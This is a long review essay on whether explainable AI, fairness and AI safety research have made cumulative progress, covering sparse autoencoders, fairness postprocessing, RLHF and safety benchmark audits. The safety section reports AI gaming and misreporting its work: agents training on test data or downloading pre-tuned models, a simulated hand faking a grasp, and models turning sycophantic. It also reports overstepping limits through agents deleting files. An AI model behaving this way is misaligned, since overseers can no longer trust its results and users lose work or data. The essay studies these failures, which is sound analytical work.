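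The narrow sense of the term describes a more distinctive research programme. Highlighting an active path shows what happened during a prediction, but to support a causal claim, a researcher must alter a component and check that the output changes as expected. Most work on feature attribution had not met this standard, so the new name came with a change of method for researchers who did meet it.

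Some of explainable AI's tools came from other fields. Sparse autoencoders, which became popular around 2023, break a network's activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They are a form of dictionary learning, a technique that neuroscientists were applying to images in the 1990s. Explainability researchers openly reused the idea on much larger models.

Sparse autoencoders also inherited problems from earlier explanation methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that users have to choose how sparse the features should be without knowing how that affects the explanation, much as LIME's users have to choose a neighbourhood. Researchers also lacked an agreed definition of the "concepts" they were extracting. Explanations based on concepts, including those from sparse autoencoders, were nevertheless the most common topic in the conference papers, at 31%, followed by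 mechanistic interpretability at 19% and the older feature attribution methods at 18%.

In 2025 Wu and colleagues published AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models, or changing their behaviour in a chosen direction. Simple baselines did better on it than sparse autoencoders. That March, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team reported negative results on practical tasks and gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. These disappointing results were good for the field, because a shared test and a strong baseline changed what researchers worked on within about two years, which had rarely happened with LIME and its successors. Sparse autoencoders may still be useful for learning how networks work, and Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt research with that aim from most of their criticism.

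### The critics and their opponents

Afroogh and colleagues would abandon much of explainable AI and have experts verify a model's predictions instead. Their criticism focuses on methods that try to win users' trust by explaining an opaque model after training, and they cite other critics who consider the field "in trouble" or already "dead". They also cite an analysis of 34 systems from 2019 to 2021, which found that most gave shallow explanations and few let users explore the system interactively.

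They mainly argue that methods such as LIME, which explain one model with a simpler one, face a dilemma. If the simpler model matched the original perfectly, people could use it instead and would have no opaque model to explain. If it doesn't match, the explanation is unfaithful, or nobody knows how faithful it is.

The second half of this argument is too strong. Researchers can measure how often a simple model agrees with the original on cases like the one being explained, and an explanation with a known error rate can be good enough for some purposes. Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that explanations often trade some accuracy for ease of use, and say that whether this is acceptable depends on the task. Verification is also limited, because it can show that a model is right 95% of the time without helping anyone recognise the other 5%. Turek's summary suggests that explanations are most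 useful in those cases.

Counting papers also overstates how independent the critics are of one another. Haufe is an author of both *Explainable AI needs formalization* and *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, although the first proposes repairing the field and the second proposes moving beyond it.

Moshkovitz and colleagues take a middle position. They want researchers to define problems and evaluate methods properly before inventing more methods, but they don't call for a pause. Some researchers think today's methods are too flawed to be worth formalising, but Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that clear goals would guide future methods as well. They answer the objection that quick experiments help practitioners sooner by arguing that good foundations would save effort on dead ends.

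The third objection is that deep learning succeeded long before anyone had a theory of it, so explainable AI could do the same. Moshkovitz and colleagues answer that deep learning had accuracy scores that rose year after year, while explanation research has no comparable sign of progress. This answer is good and fits Koch and Peterson's history of how benchmarks helped AI research recover from its disputes. But it is more an argument for better measurement than for better definitions, since AxBench gave researchers a clear result without settling what a concept is.

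Practitioners are more positive than the critics. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, most often to understand patterns in data, increase trust or debug a model. Fifteen said the methods had helped significantly, and another 11 said moderately. These answers fit poorly with their paper's opening claim that explanations rarely influence real work. They fit better with *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (Liao and Varshney, 2021), which reports that many studies found explanations improved people's understanding of a model, while many others found no conclusive improvement in their decisions. A developer who only wants to understand a model could benefit from explanations even if a doctor who uses the model makes no better diagnoses with them.

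The survey is small, and people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer it. Fifteen of the 34 respondents said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and eight either had not checked whether their explanations were faithful or had assumed they were. Some of the reported benefit could therefore come from explanations that were persuasive but wrong. Respondents mentioned 40 different methods in all, and only ten people gave rigorous research as a reason for their choice. Ease of use (18) and popularity (16) were more common reasons, so a method that explained models better would not necessarily replace LIME or SHAP.

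## Did fairness research improve on its first methods?

There is little evidence that later fairness methods improved on the first ones for data in tables, such as loan applications. In a careful 2023 comparison, a simple method from 2016 matched or beat every later method tested. Researchers made clearer progress in the mathematics of fairness, where they proved that some definitions conflict, and in the datasets they use.

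### How postprocessing works

Many fairness methods aim for error-rate parity, also known as equalized odds. In lending, this means that two rates must be the same for every group, such as every race. The true positive rate is the share of people who would repay that the model accepts, and the false positive rate is the share of people who would default that it accepts. For any two groups a and b, and for both outcomes y (repaying and defaulting):

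P(accept | group a, outcome y) = P(accept | group b, outcome y)

Moritz Hardt, a co-organiser of the first FAT/ML workshop, introduced this criterion to machine learning in 2016 with Eric Price and Nathan Srebro. They also analysed a way to meet it by postprocessing, in which developers train a model as usual and then set a separate acceptance threshold for each group.

Suppose a model scores 1,000 loan applicants from 0 to 100, and the lender accepts everyone who scores at least 50. Groups A and B have 500 applicants each, and 250 in group A would repay, compared with only 100 in group B. The lender then lowers group B's threshold to 30.

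| | Group A, threshold 50 | Group B, threshold 50 | Group B, threshold 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, of those who would repay | 200 of 250 (80%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Accepted, of those who would default | 50 of 250 (20%) | 40 of 400 (10%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |
| Wrong decisions | 100 | 90 | 100 |

With a single threshold, people who would repay are much less likely to get a loan if they belong to group B. The lower threshold removes this gap but leads to ten more wrong decisions, so overall accuracy falls from 81% to 80%. With real data, sometimes no pair of thresholds makes both rates exactly equal, and the lender has to decide some cases at random or accept a small gap.

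Postprocessing predates the work of Hardt and his colleagues. *Controlled Model Debiasing through Minimal and Interpretable Updates* (2025) lists 16 such methods, the earliest from 2010. Eleven of them require knowing each person's group at the time of the decision, which is often impractical and may cause legal trouble. Discussing a related criterion, Pessach and Shmueli (2020) point out that the law sometimes forbids treating similar people differently because of their group.

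The two main alternatives to choosing thresholds are preprocessing methods, which change the training data, and inprocessing methods, which change how the model is trained, for example by penalising it for gaps between groups. Both are more complicated, and many researchers assumed they would work better.

### Seven years of claimed improvements

Cruz and Hardt (2023) write in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* that hundreds of papers claimed to improve on postprocessing. They argue that two common errors made the comparisons behind these claims misleading.

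One error was to compare methods that allowed different gaps between groups. Researchers usually applied postprocessing with no gap, while their own methods left some gap. Suppose a new method is 80% accurate with a gap of 5 percentage points, and postprocessing is 79% accurate with no gap. The new method looks better, but it met a looser requirement. Popular software could not apply postprocessing with a chosen gap, so Cruz and Hardt wrote a program that can.

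The other error was to compare methods built on different underlying models. A fairness method that uses a powerful model can beat postprocessing on a weak one without handling fairness any better. Cruz and Hardt correct for this with "unprocessing". They take a model trained to be fair and choose the group thresholds that make it as accurate as possible, ignoring fairness. This shows how good the model's scores are. They can then postprocess the same scores to any fairness gap and compare the result with the original method.

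The researchers trained 11,000 models on six datasets, five from a US census survey and one from a survey of medical care. There were 20 kinds of model: four ordinary types, such as neural networks, and 16 pairings of an ordinary type with one of five fairness methods. For each dataset, the researchers took the most accurate model after unprocessing and postprocessed it to a range of gaps. At every gap, the postprocessed model matched or beat all the others, within the margin of error.

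The fairness methods were still useful, since they produced the most accurate model on three of the five census tasks. Cruz and Hardt suggest that extra computation may help explain such results, because some of the methods take at least ten times as long to train as an ordinary model. On those tasks the fairness methods made the scores more accurate, but developers could still use thresholds to decide how fair the final decisions would be.

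Researchers should have expected this result, because Hardt, Price and Srebro had proved in 2016 that postprocessing is close to optimal if the model's scores are close to the best possible. Other researchers constructed exceptions in 2017, but Cruz and Hardt found none in their experiments. They think the field may have overlooked the theorem.

Five fairness methods are a small sample of the literature. Far fewer methods have usable public code than have published papers, which limits what anyone can test. The study also covers only error-rate parity and tabular data, where ordinary models may already be close to the best possible. The margins of error are wide on the medical dataset, which is the smallest. Hardt was testing a method he had helped develop, although the code and detailed results are public.

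### Later tests

Other researchers have since found that postprocessing works well for yes-or-no decisions. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) compared ten methods, including Cruz and Hardt's version of postprocessing. One test used demographic parity, which requires equal acceptance rates even if the groups would repay at different rates. No group's acceptance rate could differ from the overall rate by more than 10%, with sex, age and race considered separately. Only two methods could meet this limit. Cruz and Hardt's was 77.5% accurate, close to the 78.8% of a model with no fairness method, and the other was 49.6% accurate.

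Postprocessing did badly when the output had to be a score, which a loan officer might want to see before making the final decision. A standard measure of how well scores rank people fell from 81% to about 69% with postprocessing, but barely fell with one inprocessing method. The best method therefore depends on how people will use the model. Both studies also found preprocessing weak, because it either left large gaps or, in some cases, closed them but greatly reduced accuracy.

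*Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested methods on artificial data generated to protect privacy and again found postprocessing the most reliable, although one version gave erratic results. *Meta Optimality for Demographic Parity Constrained Regression via Post-Processing* (2025) extends the theory to predictions of quantities, such as income, and shows that developers can focus on improving ordinary predictions and then adjust them for fairness. *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification* (2024) reports more mixed evidence. Inprocessing could be more accurate, but it usually couldn't make the gaps as small as postprocessing did.

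Some researchers have tried to combine inprocessing and postprocessing. *FRAPPE* (2023) converts inprocessing methods into postprocessing ones and finds that they keep their balance of fairness and accuracy. Much of their benefit may therefore not depend on changing the training. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (2026) applies inprocessing and then postprocessing, and generally gets results between those of the two methods used alone.

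*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes inprocessing, rather than postprocessing, as typically giving the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness because it optimises both together. Cruz and Hardt's experiments contradict this for the methods they tested.

Fairness methods for images have a similar problem with baselines. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, carefully tuned ordinary training on seven image datasets and found that most specialised fairness methods did not do significantly better. A general technique that randomly distorts the training images did best. By the researchers' count, it improved results for both groups on all seven datasets, while the best specialised method did so on four.

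Tan and colleagues describe this as a consistent gain in fairness, but in their own figures, the gap between groups widened on five of the seven datasets, though often only slightly. Both groups benefited, and the group already better off often benefited more. This is progress if the priority is helping the worst-off group, though perhaps not if the goal is equal performance.

A narrower gap can be just as ambiguous. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) found that methods for tabular data tend to raise acceptance rates for the disadvantaged group and lower them for the advantaged one. Earlier studies of images and language found that fairness methods often made results worse for both groups. Both outcomes would look equally good on a benchmark that reports only the gap.

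### The impossibility results

The lending example also shows why no method can satisfy every definition of fairness. After the lender lowers group B's threshold, the error rates are equal, but 200 of the 250 accepted applicants in group A would repay (80%), compared with 80 of the 160 in group B (50%). This violates predictive parity, which requires those shares to be equal.

Let t be the true positive rate, f the false positive rate and p the share of a group that would repay. The share of accepted applicants who would repay is

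tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

If two groups have the same t and f but different values of p, this share will also differ, except in special cases. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann, 2025) lists the exceptions as perfect prediction and equal repayment rates across groups.

In 2016, journalists criticised COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. It was about equally accurate for Black and white defendants, but it wrongly predicted reoffending twice as often for Black defendants as for white defendants. Starting that year, researchers proved that better engineering could not remove every such conflict between kinds of equality, so somebody has to choose which kind matters in each case.

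Later work has built directly on these results. Leininger and colleagues cite research on how close the conflicting criteria can get when the groups' rates are nearly equal. They also propose altering the data to approximate a world in which race or sex has no effect on the outcome. In that world the groups have equal rates, so the criteria agree. The theorem still holds, because equal rates are a known exception to it. The proposal assumes that the real differences between groups come entirely from past discrimination or biased data, which many people would dispute.

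Fairness researchers gave the same metric different names, but this did little harm. Pessach and Shmueli list "disparate mistreatment", "error rate balance" and "conditional procedure accuracy equality" as other terms for equalized odds. All four have the same formula, so a theorem proved under one name holds under the others. Broad words such as "transparency" have no shared formula to guarantee this.

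### Better data, but no standard benchmark

FAccT papers from 2018 to 2021 relied heavily on a few old datasets. Laufer and colleagues found 75 papers that used an existing dataset. Of these, 18.7% used Adult, 17.3% used COMPAS and 10.7% used German Credit. Adult has about 49,000 records and is used for predicting income. German Credit has only 1,000 records, from the 1970s, and coding errors make it impossible to recover an applicant's sex. The COMPAS data have serious measurement problems.

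In 2021, Hardt and three colleagues released folktables, a package of prediction tasks based on US census surveys, to replace the Adult dataset. Its income task alone has over 1.6 million records. Cruz and Hardt, Defrance and colleagues, and *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* all use folktables. The last also uses ENEM, a dataset from a Brazilian school exam. For images, Tan and colleagues use pictures of faces, from sets such as CelebA and FairFace, and of skin conditions.

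The older datasets are still in use. *FRAPPE* used Adult in 2023, and *BiMi Sheets* (2025) warned that Adult, COMPAS and German Credit were popular but unsuitable for benchmarks. Larger datasets do not always provide a useful test, either. When Cruz and Hardt restricted the census data to Black and white people, the gap was below one percentage point on two of the five tasks before they applied any fairness method.

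Biased records are a more basic problem, because a method that corrects the bias may appear less accurate. Defrance and colleagues tested this on data about 856 school students. They trained models on people's guesses about how the students would do, then compared the predictions with both the guesses and the actual results. Methods that predicted the guesses better predicted the actual results worse. This is one small dataset, and they say the census data don't have this particular bias. But records of past hiring or lending decisions might, and a benchmark based on them could rank the methods in the wrong order.

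Researchers now use the same datasets more often than they use the same test. Defrance and colleagues list seven earlier comparisons of fairness methods, which cover different methods and between two and seven definitions of fairness. Researchers keep introducing new benchmarks, often saying that existing ones are inadequate. *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (2025), for example, introduces a framework for preprocessing because existing methods lacked standard evaluation tools.

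### What FAccT published

Laufer and colleagues found that 69% of FAccT's publications from 2018 to 2021 dealt with fairness, while accountability and transparency each appeared in 26%. Most of the fairness work was about unequal outcomes between groups, and little was about fair procedures.

Laufer and colleagues also mapped the citations between FAccT papers and the works directly linked to them. Separate groups formed around fairness in machine learning, explainability, privacy, and bias in images and in word embeddings. Another large group covered social science, ethics and accountability. The most cited papers were Hardt, Price and Srebro's 2016 paper in the fairness group and the LIME paper in the explainability group. These literatures had not merged despite sharing a conference, though they might have been even more separate without it.

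Only 6.5% of the people emailed answered Laufer and colleagues' survey. They rated research on algorithms highly for its intellectual merit but lower for its benefit to society. Some criticised papers for improving a technology without addressing whether anyone should use it. One respondent complained of open contempt for engineers.

In a newer study, *Taking Stock at FAccT*, Dudy, Simson and Long (2026) let members write the questions. Participants in a 2025 conference session drafted 33 statements about what FAccT is and should be, and others added more online. 128 people cast 4,531 votes, of which 49% were to agree with a statement, 17% to disagree and 34% to pass. The number of voters was about 6.5% of the membership of the conference's main Slack channel, so turnout was again low. The level of agreement is hard to interpret because people may mostly write statements they expect others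 to support.

### The move to language models

Error-rate parity requires a decision, a correct answer and a known group for each case. A chatbot that gives career advice may provide none of these, so researchers have had to use other measures. *BiMi Sheets* lists three kinds for language models, based on how the model represents words internally, the probabilities it assigns to words, and the text it writes. The first kind resembles earlier work on word embeddings, which Laufer and colleagues' map places in a separate group from fairness in machine learning. Research on language models therefore seems to have drawn more on that work than on postprocessing.

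Traditional fairness methods remain useful when a language model has to classify people. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) compared them on tabular data with attempts to reduce bias by changing the model's prompt and the examples in it. The traditional methods consistently did better. Few studies had compared the two approaches directly, and one earlier study repeated the problem of weak baselines by comparing ways of prompting without including a traditional method.

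Tan and colleagues also tested models that handle both images and language, and found that larger models were not reliably fairer. As LLaVA grew from 7 billion to 34 billion parameters, its average accuracy rose from 68% to 71%, but the gap between groups grew from 3.9 to 7.3 points. For Gemma 3, the gap was smaller in the larger models. All the models they tested date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently.

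### Can criticism be progress?

A benchmark can't show whether narrowing a gap was the right goal, only whether a method narrowed it. Researchers who expose a misleading dataset or persuade a court to stop using a prediction tool may achieve more than a better method would, even though their work improves no benchmark score. Cruz and Hardt accept part of this argument. They take no position on whether anyone should equalise error rates, and they acknowledge critics who would use the rates only to diagnose problems or who reject the goal of equalising them.

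One of Laufer and colleagues' respondents described a split between FAccT members who value incremental progress and those who think only revolutionary change is meaningful. Another complained that FAccT had become "all about" criticism and asked whether its members wanted to do things or complain about them.

Criticism can be cumulative if it changes what later researchers do. Criticism of the COMPAS data did this, since Cruz and Hardt cite it as their reason for leaving the dataset out. Criticism of the narrow focus on outcomes for groups has had less effect on benchmarks. Tan and colleagues still measured only group differences in 2026, and they give practical reasons. Treating similar individuals alike requires a rule for deciding who is similar, which is hard to write for photographs. Asking how a decision would change if a person's race were different usually requires a model of cause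 and effect, which most datasets don't include.

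## Did safety and alignment research settle on shared problems and benchmarks?

Safety researchers settled on some shared problems but not on shared benchmarks. They still work on some problems from a 2016 agenda, and one method that grew out of those problems now shapes most chatbots. There are hundreds of benchmarks, but few have become standard, and those that researchers have compared often rank the same models differently.

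### The five problems of 2016

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) sorted accidents by what the designer got wrong. A wrong objective leads to side effects and reward hacking. A correct objective that is expensive to check requires scalable oversight. Even with a good objective, a system can do damage while it learns (safe exploration) or fail in unfamiliar conditions (distributional shift). The list spread at first, and *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety* (2019) adopted it for research on evolving programs by selection.

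Work on side effects started promisingly. Nobody can list every object that a robot should avoid breaking, so Amodei and colleagues suggested a penalty for changing the environment. But a robot penalised for any difference from the starting state would also stop people from changing things. It is better to compare the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, although doing nothing can itself cause damage, as when a robot carrying a heavy box suddenly stops acting and drops it.

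DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds (2017), a set of small simulations, tested whether an agent avoids irreversible changes. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes this test and an early method, inverse reward design, which avoids some side effects by treating the stated reward as incomplete. Other researchers tried new penalties for side effects on similar gridworlds, and by 2020 one of these penalties worked in a richer simulation called SafeLife. This research was cumulative on a small scale, but little of it carried over to language models. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) now classifies the same problem, which it calls "destructive side effects", as a form of tool misuse. One example is deleting files in pursuit of a legitimate goal.

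Reward hacking, or scoring well without doing the intended task, kept its name and became more important. It now occurs in real agents as well as in hypothetical examples such as cleaning robots. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) describes PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents have to improve other models. Some agents trained on the test data or downloaded models that someone else had already tuned.

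The term "scalable oversight" also survived, but its meaning drifted. In 2016 it meant getting an AI to behave well with limited checks, so that a cleaning robot throws out sweet wrappers but keeps stray phones without asking about every object. Researchers now mostly use it for supervising AI on tasks that people can't judge well. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) complain that it increasingly refers to feedback on reasoning steps and better mathematics scores. DeepMind's 2025 safety agenda uses the name "amplified oversight" instead.

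Safe exploration has faded most, at least in research on language models. The problem concerns robots that learn by trial and error and might try something dangerous, such as putting a wet mop in an electrical socket. OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulations for studying it, in 2019, and work continues in robotics. Language models learn mainly from text and inside contained environments, which probably made the problem seem less urgent.

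Distributional shift became a large subject of its own, usually under the heading of robustness, but safety researchers seldom test for it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks and put only five in the category that covers distributional shift and other well-documented failures that safety evaluations usually overlook.

### Learning from human preferences

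The clearest line of progress began in 2017 with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind. Two of them, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, had also worked on the 2016 agenda. People can often recognise good behaviour that they can't define in a formula, so the researchers showed them pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. A second model, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score r that predicts these choices:

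P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If clip A scores 2 and clip B scores 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%. The robot then practised to earn higher scores, while people compared clips of its latest attempts. It learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons. The researchers also saw reward hacking when a simulated hand learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that it only appeared to grasp the object.

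In 2020 OpenAI used the method to summarise Reddit posts, and people preferred the results to summaries written by humans. But when OpenAI trained the model too hard against the reward model, the predicted score kept rising while people liked the summaries less. A penalty for outputs that differed too much from the original model's reduced this problem. In 2022 OpenAI applied the same method to general instructions in InstructGPT. People preferred its answers to GPT-3's, even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters and GPT-3 had 175 billion. OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year.

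Other groups then tried to replace parts of the recipe. Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) replaced human judgements about harmful answers with those of a model following written principles. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO (2023), dropped the separate reward model and trained the language model directly on the comparisons. In its inventors' test on the Reddit summaries, it beat the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 57% for the older method. A year later, Xu and colleagues found that the older method, when carefully tuned, beat DPO on every dialogue and programming task they tried. Fairness researchers took seven years to make a similar correction. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, still uses DPO, followed by further training on problems with checkable answers.

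Research on preference training does well on most tests of cumulative progress. The problem stayed the same, researchers had to compare new methods with old ones, and companies adopted the results. But the researchers were measuring what people prefer, and people sometimes prefer answers that are unsafe or false. In 2023 Sharma and colleagues found that people and reward models sometimes choose a well-written answer that agrees with the user over a correct one. Preference training can therefore encourage sycophancy, which is now a safety problem in its own right.

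### What later agendas kept

Later agendas kept most of the 2016 problems but rearranged them. Hendrycks and colleagues' 2021 agenda put distributional shift under robustness and the gaming of objectives under alignment. It also added monitoring and "systemic safety", which includes using AI to defend computer networks. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) treats this agenda as complementary to the 2016 list but broader. Ji and colleagues' 2023 survey divides alignment into training systems well and then checking and governing them. The training part covers preference learning, scalable oversight and distributional shift. Safe exploration is not a main heading in the 2021 agenda or the 2023 survey.

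The meaning of "alignment" became wider in some respects but narrower in how researchers measured it. MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, the two common alignment tests that Ren and colleagues examined, measure which chatbot answers people like, not a superintelligence's goals. Ren and colleagues quote critics who call this "business alignment" because the preferences are often about tasks such as writing code or editing copy.

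Other researchers now use "alignment" to cover almost any bad behaviour by a model. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studies ten "alignment failures", including deception, power seeking, social bias, privacy violations and hallucination. Several of these would fit just as well under the pillars of a trustworthy AI framework. Of the five 2016 problems, only reward hacking is on the list by name. A claim that a method "improves alignment" could therefore mean that a chatbot is more helpful, less prejudiced or less likely to deceive its developers, and evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others.

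### Hundreds of benchmarks

Broad test suites for language models appeared soon after ChatGPT. DecodingTrust (2023) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from eight perspectives, including toxicity, privacy, machine ethics and three kinds of robustness. GPT-4 was generally more trustworthy on standard tests but easier to mislead with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. TrustLLM (2024) tested 16 models on six dimensions with more than 30 datasets. It also proposed principles for transparency and accountability but did not benchmark them. Both suites cover fairness, privacy, robustness and machine ethics, but DecodingTrust treats toxicity as a separate perspective, while TrustLLM includes it under safety. ForesightSafety Bench (2026) has its own set of 20 pillars.

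Several researchers have counted or audited these benchmarks. Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) made the most extensive attempt to run the benchmarks' code, spending more than 220 hours on it for *Benchmark of Benchmarks*.

| Audit | Benchmarks covered | Main findings |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 210 on AI safety | 81% test only known, predefined risks; 79% rely mainly on pass-or-fail rates |
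| Solanke | 195 on AI safety, 2018 to 2026 | 7 are "popular"; 137 have stale code repositories |
| Li and colleagues | 40 on the safety of AI agents, 2023 to 2026 | Growth from 2 in 2023, fastest in 2025 |
| Chu and colleagues | 31 on jailbreaks, hallucination and prompt injection | 39% of code repositories run without changes |

These collections overlap, so their totals can't be added together. The count of seven popular benchmarks depends partly on citations, and newer work has had little time to be cited. Solanke reports that the number of new benchmarks peaked at 57 in 2023 and suggests that researchers may be moving from making benchmarks to refining them. Li and colleagues' data point to a less encouraging explanation, that researchers moved on to agents and started making benchmarks for those.

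Benchmarks can use the same term for different measures. Solanke found three meanings of "safety score" across three benchmarks: not leaking forbidden information, being safe for a particular user, and following a weighted set of medical standards. Teams can also get different scores on the same benchmark, because when its code doesn't run, each team has to repair it and may do so differently. Chu and colleagues found that researchers tended to cite benchmarks with prominent authors and code that ran immediately, but did not favour better-written code.

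Even a well-made pass rate can mislead. Yu and colleagues recommend multiplying the share of harmful requests that a model fails to refuse by how often people make such requests. Claude 3 Haiku refused 95.1% of hateful requests and 84.8% of sexual ones, which may not seem very different. But in a large sample of real chats, 0.14% of requests were hateful and 5.93% were sexual. The formula therefore gives about 7 failures per 100,000 requests for hate and about 900 for sexual content. (The researchers' own table has a lower figure for sexual content, which does not fit their formula.)

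### What developers report

AI companies have made a few capability benchmarks standard by always reporting them, but they mostly have not done the same for safety. *SafetyPrompts* (2024) reviewed publications announcing new models and found that developers used only a small fraction of the available safety datasets, and that each developer used them differently.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, found much the same two years later. It checked seven leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, for results on nine capability benchmarks and nine safety and responsible AI benchmarks. Developers had reported 36 of the 63 possible capability results but only five of the 63 possible safety and responsible AI results, three of them for Claude Opus 4.5. Developers have since released newer models, and the report notes that they also run many internal safety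 tests. But outsiders can't use those tests to compare models, because each company designs its own and keeps them private.

Independent organisations fill part of the gap. HELM Safety, run by Stanford researchers, builds on earlier work by combining five existing benchmarks. It has little room left to measure improvement, because most models from 2024 and 2025 score between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime and child exploitation, and grades systems from "poor" to "excellent". Leading systems earn "good" or "very good" in normal use. Nearly all of them scored lower on a trial version of its jailbreak test, some by a full grade or more, but the results identify systems only by number, so a buyer can't use them to choose a system.

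### The safetywashing test

Ren and colleagues asked whether a better safety score shows better safety or just a more capable model. They call it "safetywashing" when someone presents a gain in capability as a gain in safety. Their test has three steps:

1. Collect many models' scores on ordinary capability benchmarks, such as tests of mathematics and general knowledge.
2. Combine these scores into one capability score per model, using the weighted sum that best captures how the models differ. For the 26 chat models they tested, this single number accounted for about 71% of the variation.
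3. Rank the models by capability and by the safety benchmark, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

For example, suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5 and 4 on safety. Four of the models differ by one place between the two rankings, so the correlation is 1 − 6 × 4 / (5 × 24) = 0.8, or 80%. Ren and colleagues call a correlation below 40% low. The average correlation between two capability benchmarks was 67.5%.

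| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used to study scalable oversight | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoidance of common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Chatbot answers, used as a measure of alignment | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions about people | 33.2% |
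| Human jailbreaks | Resistance to jailbreaks written by people | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −66.8% |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

About half of the benchmarks correlated closely with capability. The choice of metric could matter as much as the topic. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy on a test of general knowledge, because it rewards both right answers and well-calibrated confidence. Another common measure, which covers only calibration error, had a correlation of 20.1%.

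A benchmark that correlates highly with capabilities may still be relevant to safety. A more capable model may be less likely to repeat a dangerous medical myth, for example. Ren and colleagues accept this, but argue that such problems will shrink as models improve, so safety researchers should work on something else. That is reasonable advice about priorities if the trend continues.

Their criticism of scalable oversight is less convincing. Researchers in that area can use hard questions to test whether a new method helps a supervisor judge a model's answers. They can keep the model fixed, so a correlation across different models has little bearing on their results. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers tend to stop following such conventions once a benchmark becomes popular. They point out that Google DeepMind reported part of a bias benchmark as a safety result, although the benchmark's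 creators had included that part only as a comparison.

Later evidence mostly supports the need for the test but does not settle how much safety depends on capability. TrustLLM had also found that more capable models were generally more trustworthy. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, finds that safety and capability are only partly correlated and reports that safety training reduced vulnerability more than greater capability alone would predict.

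Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that these correlations can change sharply as more models are tested. They studied R-Judge, a benchmark in which models judge whether records of an agent's actions are safe. The correlation between models' scores for recognising harmless records and their scores on a general knowledge test was 0.85 with nine models, but fell to 0.16 with 20. Ren and colleagues' 26 models are a more reliable basis than nine, but their figures date from 2024 and could also change.

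### Do the benchmarks agree?

Wang and colleagues also ranked the same 18 models on three agent-safety benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B came first on AgentHarm, which measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, but last at recognising harmless records in R-Judge, with only 4% correct. Its AgentHarm result may not be evidence of safety, because an agent that lacks the skill to finish a harmful task also scores well.

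A more basic flaw in R-Judge's main metric is that a program can score fairly well by always answering "unsafe". The metric is the harmonic mean of two numbers: the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct and the share of unsafe records that the model catches. The program is right 52.7% of the time and catches every unsafe record, so it scores 2 × 0.527 / 1.527 = 0.69, higher than five of the 21 real models.

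Li and colleagues compared 12 models on four agent benchmarks and measured how closely the benchmarks' rankings agreed, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Agreement was 0.10. Four random rankings would average about 0.25, so the benchmarks agreed no better than chance.

Some disagreement between safety tests is healthy because they measure different skills, such as resisting hidden instructions in a web page and refusing to help a fraudster. Tests that measure similar things can agree. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test, after adjusting for general knowledge. Problems arise when a developer picks one of these scores and calls it "safety".

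### What shared measures make possible

Chen and colleagues show what researchers can do when they agree on measures. They built teams of AI agents that read the literature, propose training methods and test them on small language models. For each of the ten alignment failures, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks without reducing the model's general abilities. The researchers measured success by the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

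(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A method that raises a score from 60% to 80% achieves half of the possible improvement. The researchers took the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks, so shares of 0.4 and 0.9 give √(0.4 × 0.9) = 0.6. A method that does nothing for one benchmark gets zero overall, which made it hard to succeed by exploiting one test. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on larger models, but agents given only one benchmark to improve did not find a method that generalised.

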